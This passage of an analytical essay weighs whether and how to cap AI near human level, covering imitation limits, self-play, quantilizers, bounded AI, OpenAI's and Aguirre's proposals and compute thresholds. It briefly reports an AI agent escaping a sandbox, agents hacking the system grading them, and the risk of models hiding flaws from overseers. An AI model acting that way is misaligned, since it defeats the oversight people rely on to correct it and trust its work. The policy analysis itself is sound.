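A cap would need much less enforcement if the way AI systems learn kept them near human ability anyway. One argument for expecting this is that copying a skill is easier than discovering it. Plenty of 12-year-olds can learn calculus, but inventing it was far harder. A language model is like those children, because human text already contains what people have found out about the world, in a very compact form. Once the model has learned all that, it has to learn from the world itself by trial and error, which takes much more data and computation for each new thing it learns.

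If the argument is right, there is a "soft cap" near the top of the human range, beyond which progress continues but becomes much harder. Under such a cap, a thousand copies of a good AI researcher could still make discoveries as human researchers do, but they would be expensive to run and would often have to wait for experimental results.

### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replies that a model in pretraining has a harder job than the people it learns from, because they only had to write the text and the model has to predict it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The page's author picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633. A model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is harder than multiplying. If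 the primes have 300 digits each, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but nobody has a practical way to recover them from the product.

Predicting ordinary text can be just as demanding. Scientists get the results in a paper by running an experiment, whereas a model has to predict them from the earlier sections. A writer may spend days on a page that the model has to predict word by word, with limited computation for each word. Predicting somebody's mistakes also takes more skill than making them. An actress who can predict and perform exactly the errors a person will make may be much less error-prone than that person.

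Yudkowsky also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that predicting text is harder than being a human. Some readers objected that being a human has no fixed level of difficulty, since more intelligent people do better at it. Comparing the two tasks therefore requires a standard of performance for each. Predicting text well enough to pass for a typical person is easier than predicting it almost perfectly. The objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that pretraining keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. But that claim doesn't show how much further a model will get, since pretraining also rewards factoring 600-digit numbers, which no model has learned to do.

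A model can predict well and still do poor work. If it continues a weak chess player's game, the most likely next move may be a blunder, and the model will play it even if it could have found a better one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested asking a model what a person with far more insight than anyone in its training data would do. He expects a good enough predictor to extrapolate from ordinary people to this imaginary person, though not indefinitely.

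### Removing people's separate mistakes

A model can also beat the people it learned from by combining them. Suppose three judges each decide yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, more often than any single judge. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

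A model trained on many people's answers can produce the result of this kind of vote without anyone designing it to. In pretraining, it learns roughly what share of people would give each answer. A setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it gives each answer about as often as people did, so it does no better than their average. Near 0, it almost always gives the most common answer.

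Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this on chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small language models on games from the website Lichess, giving them only the moves and results as text, without the rules or a view of the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

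At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1,450 or more would score over 90% against one rated 1,000, the top rating in the weakest training group. The low temperature helped most in a few important positions where a typical player might blunder. But the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass the players it was trained on.

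Zhang and colleagues think this model failed because its training games were less varied. As the rating limit rose, players' moves in common positions varied less. A 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated one who makes extra mistakes, and since different players make different mistakes, a vote removes many of them. The gap between 1,500 and 2,000 isn't only a matter of extra mistakes, and a vote can't supply an idea that nearly everyone in the group overlooks.

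These results give the soft-cap argument some support. The gain shrank from about 500 points to 200 and then to nothing as the models were trained on stronger players, and no model came close to the best humans. The models had only 50 million weights, though, so larger ones might have done better. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

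In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested voting and two other ways of combining people's knowledge, using simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. In the voting test, each of 100 experts knew roughly 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest, yet a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. The wrong answers were scattered across many possibilities, so the right one was usually the most common. If the questions had been yes-or-no and each expert had been wrong 80% of the time, the majority would nearly always have been wrong.

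Real people often share misconceptions, and voting preserves them. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, as when lawyers write most of the text about law. In another test, each expert knew only 10% or even 1% of the facts, but the model came close to a perfect score when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

Abreu and colleagues also tested their model on questions that none of the experts could answer. If one expert knows who founded a town and another knows where the founder was born, a model trained on both might work out the birthplace of the town's founder. The model got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It got over 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step.

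Imitation alone can therefore give a model a range of knowledge that no person has, and some new conclusions. That would be enough to make a model superhuman at tasks that span many specialties. However, Abreu and colleagues note that their account does not cover the discovery of skills that nobody in the training data had.

### Rewarding results instead of imitation

Reinforcement learning can produce new skills, because it rewards results. For the original AlphaGo, described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They then trained a copy by reinforcement learning, having it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusting it to win more often. The copy beat the original network in more than 80% of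 games, a lead of at least 240 Elo points.

AlphaGo Zero, the version that won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie, learned without any human games. It started with random moves and improved by repeating a cycle:

1. The network suggests moves, and a search program explores 1,600 continuations before choosing one. The search usually finds a better move than the network would have played alone.
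2. The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules of Go determine who won.
3. Training adjusts the network to suggest the moves that the search chose and to predict the winner. This makes the next search stronger.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, was stronger after 36 hours than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After three days, it beat that version 100–0. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to imitate strong human players. The imitator predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn.

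Learning from people first needn't hold a system at their level. AlphaGo Master trained on human games as well as self-play, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. Human games may still have held it back somewhat, since it was rated 327 points below its sister program AlphaGo Zero, which trained without them. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that program's strength by saying it is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

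Go is unusually well suited to learning by trial and error because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and tell who has won. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, which would take someone playing one game a day more than 13,000 years. Nobody can run millions of drug trials in three days, so the soft-cap argument is more convincing for medicine than for board games.

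Mathematics and programming are closer to Go in this respect. Developers now train language models on math problems with known answers and on programming tasks checked by automatic tests. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did in the successful ones. It can't learn this way from a problem it never solves. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, 64 attempts give it a 47% chance of at least one success. If it succeeds in one in a million, that chance is below 0.01%. Pretraining on human work matters because it enables the model to solve many problems, and training on those can enable it to solve harder ones.

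AI's results in mathematics and the faster progress of reasoning models, which rely heavily on such training, fit this explanation. The lack of a measured speed-up on the WeirdML test fits it too, though more weakly, since developers haven't recently aimed this training at that kind of problem. A soft cap may well exist for work where feedback is slow or expensive. It offers little protection against AI becoming superhuman at cyberattacks, because a computer can quickly check whether an attack on a simulated network has succeeded.

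### Building in human weaknesses

Developers could instead hold a system back deliberately by training it only to imitate human work and never rewarding it for results. The AI company Conjecture has proposed a stricter approach, which is to build systems that are good at chess for the same reasons people are. An imitation-only rule would give up much of what reasoning models can do, though a system could still have broader knowledge than any person. The rule would also be easy to undo by adding reinforcement learning. AlphaGo's reinforcement learning started from a network trained only to imitate human moves, and the resulting system soon beat that network.

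In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) propose limiting an AI so that it matches human ability at a task. Game designers already do this when they make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot. For general AI, Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest restricting memory, processing speed and the number of operations per second. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because an AI could then store roughly all of English Wikipedia. At one byte per weight, 10 gigabytes would hold a model with ten billion weights, and a model with a trillion weights would need 100 times as much.

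Trazzi and Yampolskiy would also give the AI human biases, though they warn that some could lead to irrational behaviour. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things will take, might spoil the AI's plans for taking over. A preference for the status quo might make it leave things alone. These biases would presumably spoil useful plans too.

Hardware limits at least restrict what a system can do on a given machine. They don't reliably hold it at human level, because the brain may use its operations inefficiently, so an AI could do more with fewer operations. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also concede that a system under such heavy limits might not be generally intelligent. Anyone who copies the weights to a bigger computer removes the speed limit without further training.

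Deliberate mistakes are an even weaker limit. In 1950, the computing pioneer Alan Turing pointed out that a machine imitating a person would have to get some sums wrong on purpose, though it could still do the arithmetic. A model trained to make human mistakes may likewise keep the ability to avoid them. If so, a modest amount of training that rewards correct answers could stop it from making them.

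### Choosing among things people might do

A quantilizer is a system that picks a good action without looking for the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the designer starts with a range of possible actions, weighted for instance by how likely a person is to take each one. The system ranks the actions by how well it expects each to serve its goal. It then picks at random from the top fraction, *q* (the top 10% if *q* = 0.1), in proportion to the weights.

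Suppose an AI has to make money for a company, and there are 1,000 plans that a person would be equally likely to choose. The plan with the highest expected profit involves a fraud that would do $10 million of damage, which isn't included in the AI's goal.

| Who chooses | Chance of choosing the fraud | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.1% | $10,000 |
| A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 | 1% | $100,000 |
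| A system that always takes the top plan | 100% | $10 million |

A quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely as the person to take any particular action, so its expected damage is at most 1/*q* times as high, or ten times when *q* = 0.1. A smaller *q* gives better results by the stated goal but weaker protection. The guarantee also depends on the starting range of actions. If ordinary human actions are already dangerous, a limit of ten times their expected damage may be far too high.

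The protection can also fail over a series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each of which a person takes 1% of the time. A person would take all three once in a million tries. If each step falls in the top 10%, the quantilizer takes it 10% of the time, so it takes all three once in a thousand tries, 1,000 times as often as the person. Ranking whole sequences of actions would restore the tenfold limit, but the number of possible sequences soon becomes enormous.

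Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simple computer tasks with misleading goals. In one, the program had to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward, but its stated goal was to make the robot lean forward, and a system that maximised this goal made the robot fall over. Carey's quantilizers copied only the human demonstrations that scored best on the stated goal. They did better than the maximisers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only on the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than it on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task to which the theory's guarantee applied.

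Building a quantilizer for general-purpose AI may be much harder. A contributor to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem. Even a working quantilizer would limit a system's actions more than its abilities, since the system might need superhuman judgment to rank possible actions. The system's owner could weaken the limit by choosing a smaller *q*, or remove it by training the system to maximise its goal.

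### Limiting abilities one by one

Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable* proposes letting AI be very capable in one field while keeping it too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. Within that field, the system would also have to obey limits on what it may do, and people would have to be able to interrupt it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an existing example. A bounded AI could be far better than people in its own field, so this isn't strictly a human-level cap.

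One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It needs to understand the research literature and design experiments. It shouldn't be good at modelling human psychology, which would help it manipulate people, or at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a simpler program would check every experiment before the assistant ran it.

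The useful and dangerous abilities are easy to tell apart in this case, but much harder to separate in an AI programmer. Mateusz would require such an AI to be unable to introduce security flaws deliberately, but an engineer who knows how to prevent a flaw generally knows how to create one. Mateusz also rules out using bounded AI in fields that people understand poorly and where mistakes could be disastrous, including AI safety research as a whole. The approach is therefore most limiting for some of the work that people most want AI to do.

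Mateusz thought in early 2025 that keeping abilities separate was probably feasible, partly because models at the time had such uneven abilities. A model that could answer PhD-level questions couldn't play noughts and crosses properly. But this unevenness was an accident of training, and Mateusz accepted that it might not last. The proposal also leaves open whether a bounded system would stay bounded as it learned more or as people modified it.

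A developer can also leave chosen knowledge out of the training data. Mateusz suggests that a model for drug research could do without knowledge of politics and society. This is more thorough than teaching a finished model to refuse certain requests, which can leave the knowledge in its weights. It could still be easy to supply the missing knowledge, either by training the model on it or by letting the model search the web.

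Filtering removes more useful knowledge when a subject has both good and bad uses. Much of what a model needs to know to design a vaccine would also help someone design a dangerous virus. Removing a conclusion also isn't enough if the model can work it out from what remains. Abreu and colleagues' model, for example, worked out facts that none of its experts knew. A developer who wanted to keep a conclusion from a model might therefore have to remove many harmless-looking facts too, and then test whether the model could still infer it.

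## Whether AI should be stopped near human level

AI will probably stay near human level only if people decide to keep it there, because a developer can usually remove the weaknesses it builds into an AI. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI supported a limit on AI capability, though not necessarily one at human level. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want AI to empower people as much as possible, and they treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses people.

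### OpenAI's two principles

Altman and Brockman's first principle is that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their second is that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that makes humanity lose control of its future.

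One reason for a limit applies even to aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably tries to do what people want. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Suppose an aligned AI advises a government to replace its tax system, for reasons that the best economists would need 20 years to follow. Ministers could still reject the advice, but they couldn't judge whether it was right.

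People already rely on experts they can't follow, such as surgeons, but other people can check those experts. A patient can ask a second surgeon, and a medical board can investigate a bad one. If an AI system were far beyond every human expert, people could check it this way only by asking another AI.

In a post quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman wrote that the limits "can increase over time" as people gain confidence in safety measures and become more capable themselves. The second condition could make the limit circular. If drafters base the limit on the ability of people working with AI tools, each better tool raises that ability, which raises the limit and permits a better tool. A limit based on the ability of unaided people would hardly change. A usable rule has to specify whether it means people with or without AI tools.

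Altman and Brockman would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do, and suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Faisal adds that they set no timetable and give governments no role, although Amodei had published proposals for legislation a few hours earlier.

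Until someone picks a number for the limit in OpenAI's post, nobody can say that any model is over it. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, dismissed the post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits, and he is right about its present effect. But he is too harsh about the company's intentions. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and it says the pause had "a real competitive cost".

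### Aguirre's gates

Aguirre wants governments to set the limit, and to set it lower. He proposes two "gates", one to keep out superintelligence and one to keep out AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Governments would ban superintelligence outright. They would manage systems approaching the second kind with heavy oversight and strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it wasn't careless.

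Like Altman and Brockman, Aguirre doubts that people could control something far more capable than themselves. He imagines a chief executive whose whole staff works at 100 times human speed. They would do nearly two years of work between weekly meetings. With superintelligence, the staff would also be doing things the chief executive could never understand. Aguirre compares a person in that position to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the fern couldn't tell whether the company was complying, or stop anyone from rewriting the bylaws.

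Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, from control theory, which he roughly states as the rule that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has ways to vary. Read broadly, the law seems to rule out even ordinary kinds of control. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room without tracking every molecule of air, and a passenger controls a taxi by naming a street. People may likewise need to control only the few outcomes they care about. But the passenger depends on a driver willing to go there, so this reply works only if alignment succeeds. Aguirre says only that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact", because the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics.

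He is less worried about AI that is only as capable as a human expert. Societies more or less manage large numbers of clever, independent people, and he thinks they might manage such AI too. But he doesn't expect AI to stay at that level, because developers compete with one another, users can't risk falling behind their rivals, and the AI can help improve itself. He also opposes building a system before deciding whether it is too dangerous. Once it is built, its developer has spent a lot of money and wants to use it, and someone else may steal it.

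The gates would still allow a lot of AI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre lists narrow systems that are superhuman at one job, general systems that only answer questions, and general systems at human level under firm control. Developers could also combine several of these into a larger system that people can understand. For tools that act on their own, Aguirre wants a numerical guarantee, such as the probability of failure, and a reason to believe it. Engineers already publish figures like this for other equipment that can kill people.

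He asks whether society could manage even these tools, and answers "a clear…maybe". The tools could help someone make chemical weapons, produce convincing scams or put many people out of work.

### The case for stopping earlier

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, think stopping AI at human level would be too late. They helped write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that sets out the institute's position. The essay predicts that AI with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence, which will very likely pursue goals of its own, and very likely the wrong ones. The writers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if researchers build it with anything like today's methods.

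Yudkowsky and Soares cite Go as an example of how fast the last step can be. AI took a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go programs had needed over 30 years to get from beginner to champion, so the example is weak evidence of how quickly AI crosses the whole human range. But a cap at the top of the range depends on the speed of the last stretch, and the example supports their argument about that.

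A better reply is that Go programs surpassed people because their developers kept improving them, which nobody has to do. Aguirre expects the same rapid progression but agrees that it isn't a law of nature. He thinks people could prevent it if AI remained controlled by a few parties who felt no pressure to race. So the claim that AI won't stay at human level is largely a prediction that people will fail to enforce a cap.

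Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion could still be right if human-level AI is dangerous in itself. Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills*, argues that a system with the mental abilities of all humans combined, running at scale and much faster and more cheaply than people, would "run circles around anyone". It wouldn't need any ability that humans lack. A regulator could reduce this danger by limiting speed and the number of copies as well as skill. Still, thousands of copies of one model may all pursue the same goal, and a human criminal usually has trouble finding that many loyal accomplices. In the incident that alarmed Amodei, the agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

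It is also hard to know where danger begins. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, knowing that the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Slowing to 50 doesn't remove the danger, so he repeats in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), "You need to stop the car!" The comparison assumes that the driver can learn nothing by creeping forward. A driver who can get out and feel for the edge has some reason to continue slowly, and AI developers do test their models as they go. But a test helps only if it detects the danger before the model can do serious harm.

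Mowshowitz thinks sincere disagreements about AI usually come down to how capable people expect it to become. That explains why someone who expects AI to level off sees little need for a cap, but not why Amodei, who expects it to become extremely powerful, still opposes stopping. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well.

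### Cures that come later

The most obvious harm of a cap is that some people will die of diseases that more capable AI would have cured. Amodei knows that a delay of a few years can be fatal, because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure within that time.

Aguirre admits that cures will take longer and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the cost is smaller than it looks, because biologists with strong tools can do much of what a data centre full of digital geniuses would do. He also argues that waiting is the safer mistake, because people could still build superintelligence later, but if they rush and lose control they may never get another chance. He says almost everyone would still share in the rewards, but this is true only if the wait is short, since someone with an incurable cancer today would not survive a 20-year wait.

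A rough calculation gives an idea of how much safety a delay would have to buy. Counting each life equally, and only the lives of people now alive, a cap is worth its cost in deaths if it reduces the risk of human extinction by more than

(deaths that AI would prevent each year × years of delay) / world population.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI without a cap would prevent half of those deaths, starting at once, then a ten-year cap has to reduce the risk by

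(30 million × 10) / 8 billion ≈ 3.8 percentage points.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he would tell governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, according to Bensinger and colleagues. At that level of risk, the cap would have to remove more than a third of the danger to be worthwhile. Hinton has also put the risk above 50%, and then removing a thirteenth of it would be enough. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% should reject the cap on these terms, because even removing all of the risk wouldn't make up for the deaths.

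The calculation probably overstates the harm of waiting. Permitted tools would still prevent some of the deaths, clinical trials would delay new treatments anyway, and many of the people saved would be old. Counting future generations would make extinction far worse and strengthen the case for the cap. But a cap that doesn't work would lead to deaths with no benefit.

### Power and rivals

In August 2026, Sam Altman warned that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI and leave everyone else without a say, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI…* (2026). OpenAI separately describes a future in which power is "broadly distributed" as the safer one. A cap could make power less widely distributed, because companies that already have models near the limit could keep selling them while the cost of licences and inspections keeps new competitors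 out. A government might also exempt its own army or intelligence service from the cap.

Aguirre replies that uncapped AI would concentrate power much more, because it could replace whole organisations of people. Whoever controlled it would no longer need those people's cooperation, and if nobody controlled it, the AI itself would hold the power. He doesn't think releasing model weights publicly solves the problem, since users can remove the safeguards. He would prefer publicly owned or nonprofit AI, payment for the people whose data trains it, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first.

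A cap may help to spread power. If the leading company can't go beyond the limit, its competitors have time to catch up. But the company with the most chips can still run the most copies of its model, so a cap on capability alone shifts competition from building better models to acquiring more computers.

Rivals who ignore the cap are a harder problem. Amodei opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If the United States stops at human level and China doesn't, the cap leaves superintelligence to China instead of preventing it.

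Aguirre argues that this assumes the winner would be able to use superintelligence once it had it. He describes the contest between the United States and China as a race to determine "which nation superintelligence gets first". The race would be dangerous even if someone could win it, because a nuclear-armed government that saw its rival nearing superintelligence would have strong reasons to sabotage the project or go to war over it. Aguirre finds some hope in the later Cold War, when both sides came to see that a nuclear war couldn't be won and agreed to reduce their arsenals.

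The strength of the rivalry objection therefore depends on whether anyone can control superintelligence. Coming first may bring an enormous advantage if somebody can, but it brings none otherwise. Even if Aguirre is right that nobody can, the race can go on, because one government that wrongly believes it can keep control is enough to frighten the others. Ending the race would require both sides to believe in the danger, as they did with nuclear war.

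In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. This would test whether China is determined to race regardless. If it is, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. This plan limits the harm from a failed attempt, but it still gives up some of the American lead, which Lifland thinks is far shorter than the many years that safety work requires.

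### Progress that piles up behind the limit

A cap on finished models doesn't stop researchers from finding better training methods or manufacturers from making better chips. If the cap later fails, AI capability could jump much further at once than it would have without the cap.

Genewein and colleagues' trends indicate roughly how large the jump would be. If chips improve 1.5-fold a year and methods threefold, the same money buys 4.5 times as much effective training each year. After five years under a cap, it would buy about 1,800 times as much (4.5⁵). Progress in methods would probably slow if nobody could test them at full scale or profit from them, so the true figure might be much lower. Even a tenth of that, 180 times, would be a large jump, and people would have had no experience with the models in between.

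Lifland's modelling suggests that a developer gains little time by holding back training while research continues. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay of this kind pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because continued research makes up for about 94% of it. He thinks the model somewhat underestimates the delay's effect.

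Supporters of a cap can respond by limiting research as well. Lifland favours caps on the computation that companies use for AI research, while Amodei would rather block individual models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities. Supporters could also raise the limit in small steps, which OpenAI's two principles would allow. If each step permitted only three times as much effective training as the last, researchers could study every new generation before moving on. This would make an orderly exit from the cap much safer, but would do nothing about a company or country that secretly breaks it after five years.

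### Holding AI at human level to work on safety

Some people want to stop near human level only temporarily, and use the AI to work on making its successors safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this "AI for AI safety". In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025), he describes controlling both AIs' motivations and what they are able to do, well enough to use their labour on this problem.

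Amodei doesn't want to halt progress, but he makes a good case that extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023. He thought the pause proposed that year made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their safety was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show the behaviour that researchers need to understand. He thinks an extra year or two to study it, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

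The plan can work only if the pause is long enough for researchers to learn how to align superintelligence. Lifland expects this to take many years, rather than one or two, even with AI to help them. The delays now available are much shorter.

| Waiting period before a new model may help with AI research | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
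|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delays are Lifland's median estimates, with wide uncertainty, and they assume that developers observe the waiting period between improvements. By these estimates, even the longer waiting period would not provide the extra year that Amodei hopes for.

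AI workers could get more safety research done in the time available. If safety research follows Greenblatt's model of AI research, ten times the labour with the same computers makes it 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast, so ten years' worth of research would take nearly three years. A company that stopped trying to make its models more capable could also give the freed computers to its safety researchers. With ten times the labour and ten times the computation, the same work would take one year. This extra computation is an advantage of a full stop over a waiting period, during which companies keep improving their models by other means.

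The AI also has to be trustworthy enough for the job. A model with bad goals could hide flaws in its successor or give it the same goals. A model that optimizes only for a high score could be almost as useless, because it might produce research that only looks good to its supervisors. The agents in the incident that Amodei describes tried to hack the system that was grading them, and that behavior would make an AI a poor safety researcher.

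Carlsmith argues, in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, that an AI with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This standard is much easier to meet than perfect alignment, particularly if people also restrict what the AI can do. But it is hard to know beforehand which inputs matter. A model may behave well in thousands of ordinary tasks and badly in the first one that gives it a real opportunity to escape.

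Aguirre thinks using each AI to align the next is a mistake. In his story, a fern charms a first grader into looking after it. The first grader writes instructions for a second grader, who writes some for a third grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step seems to work, but the company ends up doing what the fern wants only if the people running it happen to care about ferns. If each handover has a 95% chance of preserving the original aims, ten handovers have only about a 60% chance of preserving them.

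People can inspect the early handovers to AI and refuse to continue. A cap near human level keeps the handovers at the stage where people can still do this. It doesn't help with later ones unless research done during the pause gives people better ways to inspect AI that is more capable than they are.

That research is useful only if people can tell whether it is right, and much of it is harder to check than a proof. Researchers could at least test a method for detecting dangerous goals by training models with hidden faults and seeing whether the method finds them. If it finds 20 out of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. Even then, planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident or that a more capable model tries to hide.

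Aguirre prefers evidence in the form of a mathematical proof that a program has some property, such as that a person can shut it down. Programmers can write such proofs today for short programs and simple properties, and AI that is good at proofs could extend this to longer programs. This may be the safety work best suited to human-level AI, since a computer can check every step and nobody has to trust the system that wrote the proof. People still have to make sure that the proof covers the right property. For example, a proof that an off-switch stops a program on one computer does not show that it would stop a copy running on another.

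## Limiting training compute

Capping AI near human level requires a numerical limit, and most draft laws and treaties set that limit on training compute. An inspector can refuse a large training run before it starts, but can't get a test score until the model exists. Large runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. Sastry and Heim (2024) made an early general case for governing AI through compute, but warned that badly designed rules could harm privacy and centralise power.

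### Counting the operations

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs for each weight (or parameter) per token. It multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about 4 more.

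A model with 200 billion weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

If an H100, an Nvidia chip that treaty drafters often use as a unit of computing power, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would need about 70 days for this run. Nobody would use that many chips for that long by accident, and it would be hard to hide their use.

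The count still depends on some conventions. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula should include only those. Chips also do at least twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones, so a limit has to specify the precision of the operations it counts.

A developer might also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, which gives the small model some of the larger one's ability with little compute. Aguirre would add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total, along with the compute for preparing data and for later training. He would leave out trial models that people looked at and discarded.

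### Thresholds in force and proposed

The two laws in the table below use compute to decide which models need extra precautions. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", so its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Neither law forbids training a larger model.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, written at MIRI, that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. Some existing models were trained with more than that, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but not train new ones of that size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that four specify compute thresholds.

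| Law or proposal | Training compute | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| | Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10²⁵ | Ban |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Registration |
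| | Above 10²⁷ | Ban |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ | Licensing or monitoring |
| | Above 10²⁷ | Ban |

A compute limit can only be a cautious guess at where human level lies, because nobody knows of a compute figure that corresponds to it. The strictest and loosest bans in the table differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they chose a low figure as a precaution. Any figure for human level would also depend on the task, the training data and the methods in use at the time.

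Aguirre would also ban running an AI system at more than 10²⁰ operations a second. His estimates for o3 suggest where that figure comes from. If o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on a puzzle, a computer at the limit would need 10 to 100 seconds for it, about as long as a competent person. Ordinary writing takes far less computation. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per weight, so a 200-billion-weight model running at the limit could write 250 million tokens, or nearly 2,000 novels, a second. The limit would hold AI to roughly human speed only on problems that require an enormous amount of computation.

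### How a fixed limit erodes

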